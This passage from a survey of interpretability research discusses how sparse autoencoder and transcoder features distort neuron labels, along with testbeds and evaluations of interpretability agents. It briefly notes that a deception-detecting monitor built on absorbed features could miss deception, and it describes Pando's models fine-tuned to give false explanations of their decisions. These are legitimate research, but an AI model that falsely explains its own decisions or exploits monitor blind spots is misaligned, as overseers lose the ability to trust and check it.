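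The remaining gap came from the attribution method, which estimates each neuron's influence. Bad estimates rank some important neurons too low, so the circuit has to include many useless ones to reach them, and the concept looks spread out even if it isn't. The usual method, integrated gradients, gradually changes the activations from those of one sentence to those of its counterpart and averages the estimated effects along the way. It is noisy in deep networks and took ten passes through the model. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation for the given sentence and needs one pass. RelP improved the neuron circuits more than the SAE circuits, which closed the gap.

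The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to label. This test covered only subject-verb agreement, so it could not show whether a neuron essential to that task also responds to many unrelated things in other texts.

A second experiment, which bears more directly on labels, asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Increasing or reducing a group's activations changed the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six. One neuron, whose label was about the word "is" in connection with state capitals, could by itself switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So some neuron labels do identify neurons that affect the model's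 answer. But these 23, selected for their clear descriptions, were only 9% of the neurons found. Arora and colleagues say their approach still needs, among other things, better automatic descriptions.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), the most recent direct comparison, uses transcoders. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations, while a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input; both use a large dictionary of sparse features. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's two poles separately and kept only the strongest activations on each token. They then tested how easily examples of one neuron or feature could be distinguished from examples of others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the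 whole activation range.

One reason for the similarity is that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both its encoder and its decoder pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron pole. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest, but 58% and 83% of feature activations, because they are active much more often than other features. An agent that labels the features active on a token in these layers is mostly labelling neurons.

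The copies aren't exact, because a neuron feature typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. In effect, the transcoder has removed many of the neuron's weaker firings. This would help explain why features do better than neurons across the whole range of activations but not at the top. A researcher could get part of the same benefit by ignoring a neuron's weak activations.

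In early layers, neuron features are much rarer, and dictionaries also have a clear advantage for specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that activated each one most contained the phrase for 76% of the features and almost none of the neurons. An agent that starts from these top-activating texts would find most of the phrases from the features and hardly any from the neurons. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons and may need less help from dictionaries. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the neurons matched 20% of the phrases.

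Dictionaries can also pick out a concept from a combination of polysemantic neurons, as in the example with the bus and the skier. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 fire, and no neuron in that layer is devoted to the colour. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons represent "red" cleanly, and the firings that a neuron shares with such a feature form a distinct cluster among all its firings. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure, however, whether the model uses "red" as a separate feature or only the three neurons.

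*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes another way to obtain such combinations, by looking for groups of neurons directly. The resulting features match SAE features on interpretability tests and work better for changing a model's behaviour. A neuron can belong to several groups, so an agent would label each group rather than give each neuron a single label.

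## What do sparse-autoencoder features leave out or distort?

Labels for SAE features usually score higher than labels for neurons. But training rewards an SAE only for reproducing activations with little total feature activation, and it can often do that best with features that differ from the network's own concepts. An agent that labels every feature therefore may not have described the whole layer.

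### One concept becomes several

A small dictionary may contain a single feature for punctuation marks. A larger one, trained on the same activations, may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) attribute this feature splitting to the sparsity penalty, which discourages activating many features at once. If the larger dictionary also had a general punctuation feature, every comma would activate two features. If the comma feature's direction already includes the punctuation direction, only one has to activate.

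Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They used Google DeepMind's SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one of them, feature 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to those that start with a capital "L". To find such cases automatically, the researchers trained a probe for each letter on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly improved the probe for "L" but made almost no difference for "N". Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

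"Tokens that start with a capital L" is a correct label, and Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a problem in themselves. Barez and colleagues point out that splitting can even help, for example if a feature for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and another for river banks. But splitting does distort the list of labels as a whole. An agent could label every feature correctly and never mention punctuation, even if the network uses that concept. The length of the list is also no guide to the number of concepts. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found that when they doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts.

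The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts that occur together. Even if a network represents colours and shapes separately, an autoencoder incurs a smaller penalty for using one "red triangle" feature than for using two features, "red" and "triangle". An agent would probably label the merged feature correctly, but a reader of the label might conclude that the network represents red triangles as a separate category.

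### A feature for S that skips "short"

Feature 6510, in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires there instead and responds only to variants of that word, such as "SHORT". An agent labelling feature 6510 would see exemplars that all start with S, try a few more such words, get activations, and return the label "words that start with S" without finding the exception.

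The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "short" by adding two perpendicular directions, "starts with S" at strength 1 and the word's own direction at strength 5. An SAE with one feature for each direction reproduces this exactly, with a total activation of 6. If the SAE instead tilts the "short" feature so that its direction contains five parts of the word to one part of S, that feature alone reproduces the activations exactly, at a strength of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the second solution. The S feature must then stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include the S direction twice. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

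They found the same pattern in the real SAE. Feature 1085's direction overlaps only slightly with the S direction a probe had found, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it supplies a similar amount of S. The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter while switching off one feature at a time. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than switching off any other. This effect was no longer significant after they subtracted the S direction from feature 1085, which shows that the model had been relying on the S component of the "short" feature.

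Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one concept never occurs without a more general one. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing on cases of the specific one. Such hierarchies are common among real concepts. In a model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 features. The matching feature in a dictionary of 1,000 did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

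An agent would have trouble noticing this. If a feature skips one S word in twenty, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten test words all activate it. An agent that did try "short" might wrongly narrow the label to S words that don't describe size. The accurate label is "words that start with S, except 'short' and a few others", but the exceptions depend on which narrower features the dictionary contains, so nobody could predict them from the concept. The label for feature 1085, "the word 'short'", is also incomplete. It covers every input that activates the feature but omits that the feature also encodes starting with S.

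To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's features. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of it and pointed partly in the probe's direction. This method undercounts absorption because it misses words where several features share the letter or the main feature only weakens. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and in models from three families. It was worse in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, so enlarging a dictionary to find rarer concepts also makes the labels of general ones less reliable.

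They consider this most serious for features meant to track something like bias or deception. A monitor that relied on a "deception" feature could miss some kinds of deception completely, even though the feature's exemplars and label looked right.

### Weak activations and near-duplicates

A label may also fit a feature's strong activations but fail on its weak ones. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had Llama 3.1 70B label features from examples at ten activation levels, then tested the labels at each level. The labels became less accurate as the activations got weaker, even though the examples used to write them included weak activations.

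Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested labels for more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. A language model read each label and three texts that activated the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, respectively, then tried to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked all three correctly 64.1% of the time for most features, but 61.8% for the quarter of features that contribute the largest share of the total activation. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it. Ideally, though, labels for these features would be the more accurate ones, because these features appear in more explanations of what the studied model is doing than any others.

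The same dominant features are also more likely to have near-duplicates, or other features with almost the same direction. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. An agent would therefore give them different labels, and both labels would be right about the inputs. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, both raised the score of the word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). A reader could not tell from the labels alone that the features have much the same effect.

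### The part that no feature covers

The reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals the activations x. Researchers often report the explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B explains about 0.85 of the variance. If part of the remaining 15% or so represents a concept, that concept has no feature, so an agent that labels features can't find it.

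Researchers test how much the missing part matters by putting the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations. When Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did this one layer at a time, the model's prediction error rose by 0.5% to 1.6%. But an average can hide large losses on rare material. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

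Small errors also add up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every layer of neurons with sparse features. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. When researchers trace a single prompt this way, they usually add a correction at each layer so that the activations match the original model's exactly. These corrections have no labels, so an explanation in terms of features can look complete even when the corrections account for part of the computation.

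### Another seed, another dictionary

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

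Only 42% of the features were shared, which leaves about 19,000 in each dictionary without a counterpart. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose labelled every feature in two of the dictionaries and found that features common to many seeds had better labels on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87, against an average of 0.72. The closest feature in the other dictionary responds to characters inside longer, often non-English words. An agent labelling that second dictionary would have found no feature for the court citations, so a concept's absence from a list of labels is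 poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

How much SAEs trained from different seeds overlap depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained for longer overlapped more. SAEs with a penalty on total activation were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier work had found that smaller GPT-2 SAEs of the older, penalty-based kind shared more than 90% of their features. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent and clear features tend to survive a change of seed, and broad groups of related features are more stable than individual ones.

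Part of the cause may lie in the activations. Barez and colleagues explain that when many directions lie close together, several sparse combinations can fit equally well, so the sparsity penalty can't single out the one the network used. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that other divisions may be equally good. An agent's label can be accurate for a feature that a second training run would not produce.

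### Good labels for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good labels show that a network has learned anything. (A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models.) They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three untrained versions of each. The first had the weights from before training began. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

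The researchers trained SAEs on the residual streams of all these versions, using 100 million tokens of text. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and to do the fuzzing test. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the largest network, the scores for the trained version and all three untrained versions overlapped across the layers. The trained and untrained scores were further apart in the smallest networks. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random embedding every time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to 0.5.

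The control suggests that good labels can come from the input tokens alone. Even an untrained network represents "bus" the same way each time the word appears, so an SAE can devote a feature to it. The label "the word 'bus'" will then pass the test although the network has learned nothing about buses. Heap and colleagues found that features from the untrained networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average label score didn't reflect that difference.

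Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the concepts' strengths, most of them zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the concepts. The other is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. In a toy experiment, SAEs could represent structured data much more sparsely than pure noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small untrained network, so the network had made even noise look sparse. They leave open which explanation matters more in the Pythia models.

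Heap and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Label scores did distinguish the trained network from a random one in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, and SAEs distinguished trained chess networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to a particular input token.

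Korznikov and colleagues kept the model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma-2-2B, labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one, and worked about as well for editing facts in the model.

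This is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, so the features had a lot of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58. When they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to other methods, which can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

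### How far do the repairs work?

Bussmann and colleagues argue that some failures people considered fundamental come from the training procedure, and that changing it can reduce them. Their Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries. For example, the first few hundred features must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, then the whole dictionary, and the loss adds up all the reconstruction errors. Absorption therefore increases the loss. If the S feature in the smallest dictionary stopped firing on "short", that dictionary would reconstruct "short" badly, because the specialised feature lies outside it.

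On artificial data with a hierarchy of concepts, a standard SAE absorbed general features, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered them. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and fewer merged concepts, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. As the dictionary grew, its performance on practical tasks held steady or improved, while other designs often got worse. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that a standard set of SAE tests ranks Matryoshka designs highest at moderate sparsity.

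Matryoshka SAEs still have the other defects. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't ensure that the same features reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. Zhang and Wang found that the dominant features of Matryoshka SAEs were harder to label than the rest, by four percentage points. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE was among the designs that missed more than 90% of the known features.

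Two methods keep a single dictionary but change the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a penalty that treats each input separately, which lets an SAE use different features for the same concept on different inputs. It adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts, during training, patterns of words that occur together, which reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Either method should make a label such as "starts with S" more reliable. They may do less to improve agreement between training runs, since Paulo and Belrose found signs that absorption isn't the main reason runs with different seeds learn different features.

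Transcoders are fitted more directly to what the network computes, because they learn to predict a layer's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them with SAEs on a network with known features and found transcoders better on every measure. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose tested transcoders on ordinary language models and added a "skip" connection, a set of weights that carries part of the input straight to the output. The table compares SAEs with these skip transcoders when 32 features are active on each token.

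| Model | Fuzzing accuracy, SAE / skip transcoder | Detection accuracy, SAE / skip transcoder | Rise in prediction error, SAE / skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% / 86.4% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 1.10% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% / 89.5% | 72.7% / 83.8% | 0.49% / 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% / 85.7% | 71.7% / 79.4% | 1.50% / 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% / 84.6% | 75.8% / 79.6% | 1.60% / 0.53% |

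Skip transcoders have better labels than SAEs and damage the model's predictions less in all four cases. Their labels also stay more accurate on weak activations. But the skip connection has no features, so an agent that labels the dictionary leaves out everything that passes through the connection. Without the connection, a transcoder for Pythia-160M still had much better labels than the SAE but raised the prediction error slightly more, by 1.23%. Transcoders showed about as much absorption as SAEs.

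A more drastic fix is to change the network to suit the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that trains a language model further, together with its SAE, while keeping the feature directions nearly at right angles to one another. Each set of activations then has only one sparse description, so different runs should recover the same features. But the labels would describe the altered model, and anyone who wanted to understand the original would have to show that the two work in the same way.

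### Labelling a second network

To an agent labelling them, SAE features resemble planted functions more than neurons do, because a short phrase more often covers what activates a feature. But a correct label for an SAE feature describes part of a second network that researchers fitted to the original one, whereas a correct label for a planted function, such as "road transport", describes what the testers built. Testing the SAE feature on more sentences cannot show whether the original network contains anything that matches the label.

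Barez and colleagues suggest three checks on the original network. Switching off the feature should remove the concept from the model's behaviour, switching it on should produce the concept, and neither should change much else. The S feature would fail the first check on "short", because the model can spell that word while the feature is inactive. An agent could not discover this just by reading activations. It would need to change them and watch the model's answers, and it would need a separate way to recognise the concept, such as a probe, to know which words to try.

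## Can superposition be planted in a testbed?

A single planted function can respond to several concepts, as a polysemantic neuron does, but it can't reproduce superposition because it has no neighbouring neurons to share the concepts with. Reproducing superposition takes at least a whole layer with overlapping features, and testers must still know what each feature is. Researchers have compiled programs into network weights, trained networks to follow known programs, generated artificial activations and fine-tuned rules into a real language model. None of these testbeds yet gives an agent overlapping features whose names the testers know.

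### Programs compiled into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One program reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "cxa" the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input. A layer of neurons sets one of the other two to 1 wherever the letter is "x". An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, averages that number over the positions so far and writes the result into the remaining dimension.

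The testers therefore know what every dimension means and which part of the network computes it. But Tracr gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to the rest, so no features overlap. Most of the weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024). Such networks may be too easy a test. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) got a perfect score on all the Tracr tasks it was tested on.

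Lindner and colleagues then tried to force the features to overlap. They added a table of weights that compresses the residual stream whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this table, with the goal of matching the original network's answers and the output of each layer. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

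The researchers knew the original directions, so they could see what happened to them in an eight-dimensional version. The variables needed for the answer mostly kept their own dimensions, and the irrelevant letters "a", "b" and "c" disappeared. The directions for different positions overlapped, as expected from the toy models of superposition, since a token has only one position. The input "x" and the variable marking it also overlapped, apparently because they carry nearly the same information.

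But compression can make the answer key wrong. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to encode the position as a single number. An agent that correctly described the new encoding would disagree with the answer key.

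These programs may also limit how much features can overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures overlap as the effective number of features divided by the number of dimensions. The effective number is e^H, where H is the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. Three features with equal shares count as three, so storing them in two neurons gives a ratio of 1.5. As the researchers compressed Tracr networks for reversing and sorting sequences, the ratio rose to about 1 and stopped. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually failed. The likely reason is that these programs use their variables on almost every input, while superposition works only if most features are usually absent.

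Even successful compression would do little to mix functions within the hidden neurons, because Lindner and colleagues compressed only the residual stream and left the neurons' weights unchanged. Each neuron still has the function the compiler assigned to it, but receives a noisier input.

### Networks trained to follow a program

To get networks with more natural weights and a known structure, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to imitate 85 Tracr programs and one circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or a layer of neurons. During training, they swapped an assigned component's activations between inputs, as Huang and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL. The network had to change its answer exactly as the program would after the same swap.

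This isn't enough, because unassigned components could also carry out part of the computation. The researchers therefore swapped the activations of those components too and penalised any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do.

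InterpBench doesn't test superposition. Each network performs a single task and, according to Gupta and colleagues, therefore has too few features to show superposition. The answer key also covers only whole heads and layers, so it has no ground-truth labels for individual neurons.

However, agents have tried to explain these networks. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions for 163 components in 84 of them. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. It can try up to three hypotheses, then chooses one of five role categories, describes the component in words and states what the whole network does.

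| Model running HyVE | Role category | Component description | Whole task | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category would score 0.44. Describing a component was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed.

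Agents can also get the whole task right without studying the network, since they receive examples of its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model, on 31 of the circuits. Both described the task correctly 77% of the time, but Claude Code changed the network's activations in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

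### Artificial activations with known features

Researchers can test SAEs without a network, because an SAE needs only activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. For each sample, a program chooses which features are active, multiplies each active feature's direction by a strength and adds up the results. About 34 features are active at a time. Base rates range from 0.05% for the rarest feature to 40% for the most common.

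Many of the features form hierarchies of the kind that leads to feature absorption. Testers can change the frequencies, strengths, hierarchies and correlations separately. They can also increase the overlap by reducing the number of dimensions, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* did in October 2026.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features they matched. Simple probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information but the SAEs didn't separate it cleanly. As the overlap increased, one SAE design, which picks features one after another, reconstructed the activations better, but its features matched the real ones less well. Someone who didn't know the real features would have seen only the better reconstruction and taken it for an improvement.

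Other synthetic sets differ mainly in size and in how they control the overlap between features. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions. Their SAEs mostly missed these features, and only one design recovered nearly all of them, in one of two settings. The benchmark in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adjusts the feature directions to keep the overlap between any two below a chosen limit. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the known features in SynthSAEBench to check whether common SAE scores follow true quality.

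An agent can't label the features in SynthSAEBench because they have no meaning. Each feature is a random direction that activates at random, and there is no text for an agent to read or write.

### Rules hidden in a real language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and planted a rule in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with whatever superposition it already has. A typical rule decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, of which only one to four matter. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of the model on such rules, training some to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

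GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to state the rule. Another model used the stated rule to predict further decisions. When the copies gave no explanation or a false one, tools that estimate each field's influence on the decision raised prediction accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Labelled SAE features did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many tools mostly reflect which fields and values are in the input rather than which ones determine the decision.

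The answer key covers only the rule. Nobody knows which neurons in Gemma apply it, so the testers can grade an agent's description of the model's behaviour but not the agent's neuron labels.

| Testbed | What the testers know | Do features overlap? | Agents tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | every variable and its direction | no | apparently none directly |
| Compressed Tracr | the program, but not always the new encoding | somewhat | apparently none |
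| InterpBench | which head or layer performs each step | too few features to show it | yes |
| SynthSAEBench | every direction and when it is active | yes | none, as the features have no meaning |
| Pando | the rule, but not where it is | as much as in Gemma | yes |

### A planted neuron with adjustable faults

Testers could fill the gap by giving overlapping features FIND's concepts. Suppose they start with one neuron for road transport and winter sports, and add interference from cooking. As in FIND, a language model judges whether an input goes with each concept, but the inputs are short texts, so one input can contain two concepts. The activation is

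a = ReLU(10T + wS + kC)

where T, S and C are the judgements for road transport, winter sports and cooking. The testers use *w* to set the strength of the second concept and *k* to set the interference. How often a concept occurs depends on the texts rather than the function, so they also need a collection of texts from which the agent can request the 15 strongest exemplars.

FIND's graded judgements would make the weaker settings harder to distinguish. If Vicuna gave a word about skiing its average value for unrelated words, the road transport term would wrongly add 0.8, about as much as the word's correct contribution if *w* were 1. The testers should therefore round each judgement to 0 or 1 before using it.

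In the table, the third column gives winter sports' share of all texts about either main concept.

| Setting | *w* | Winter sports' share | *k* | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concepts | 10 | 50% | 0 | seeing both concepts but returning one, or one vague label |
| Weak second concept | 3 | 50% | 0 | relying on the strongest exemplars, which are all about road transport |
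| Rare second concept | 10 | 1% | 0 | stopping when the exemplars agree, since all 15 miss winter sports 86% of the time |
| Weak and rare | 3 | 1% | 0 | failing to explore far from the first concept |
| Cooking lowers the activation | 10 | 50% | −5 | testing concepts only one at a time |
| Cooking raises it slightly | 10 | 50% | 1 | giving a faint response the same weight as a main concept |

When *k* is −5, the word "oven" alone gives an activation of 0, as any irrelevant word would. An agent would find the interference only by testing a text mentioning both a bus and an oven, which gives 5 instead of 10. The testers should mark each concept separately and count false labels.

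In the last row, calling cooking "interference" is arbitrary. If *w* were also 1, the neuron would respond identically to winter sports and cooking, and no experiment on the neuron could show that one was a weak second concept and the other noise. The distinction depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation, so planting superposition requires more than one neuron.

The earlier triangle of three features in two neurons would be enough. With these concepts, neuron 1 would be T − 0.5S − 0.5C and neuron 2 would be 0.87S − 0.87C. The testers could ask the agent to label both poles of each neuron and then find the three directions that each represent one concept, and they would know the correct answers to both.

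A larger version might store FIND's 140 concepts in 50 neurons. If the testers used random directions, as SynthSAEBench does, every neuron would respond slightly to almost every concept. This would resemble the residual stream more than a layer of hidden neurons. If each concept used three neurons, each neuron would respond to about eight concepts on average, a milder form of the mixture in Pythia's early layers. The testers could imitate the neurons Cammarata describes by giving each neuron one strong concept and a few weaker, related ones.

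In every version, the testers would know the planted features, but they would also have chosen how much those features overlap. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the testers couldn't tell which settings are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their own benchmark has this problem.

### Using published analyses as the answer key

Testers can avoid planting anything by comparing an agent's findings with those of people who have already studied the same network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay and colleagues, does this for six published circuits. One of them completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A Claude-based agent investigated each component with an average of 14 tool calls, then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions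 matched.

The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Neither was consistently better, so designing its own experiments did not reliably improve the agent's agreement with the researchers, though agreement does not reflect how thoroughly an explanation was tested.

Some of the published labels were also doubtful. Researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head's other behaviour could lose marks for not matching the published label, even if its description was more accurate.

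Claude seemed to have memorised one published answer, the "Mary and John" circuit. It listed the heads and their roles when asked about the circuit without any experiments. The judge, GPT-5, also appeared to remember parts of the answer. To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory can't explain everything. Performance hardly changed with less noise, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or still found the pattern in the data.

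The agent's instructions also favour a single label. The agent has to give a "unified hypothesis" that explains a component's role in most of the prompts, so it has little reason to report a role that appears in only a few.

### Swapping components with similar labels

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing in advance what each head does. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately those that determine what it outputs. After each exchange, they measure how much the next-token probabilities change, and average the results over 40 prompts to get a distance between the two heads.

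They use these distances to calculate a silhouette score for the agent's groups. Gupta and Kumar used the same measure for image patches. A negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
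| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems group heads better than chance but usually worse than the human researchers. The published groups don't score highly either, so a low score is hard to interpret. The heads in a published group may not share a function, or the swap may be a poor test of whether they do. For example, a head in a late layer receives different input from one in an early layer, so two heads could have the same function and still not be interchangeable. Scores also varied considerably between runs of the same system.

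The test checks how an agent groups the heads but not how it labels the groups, so an agent that grouped them perfectly and then swapped the labels of two groups would get the same score. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

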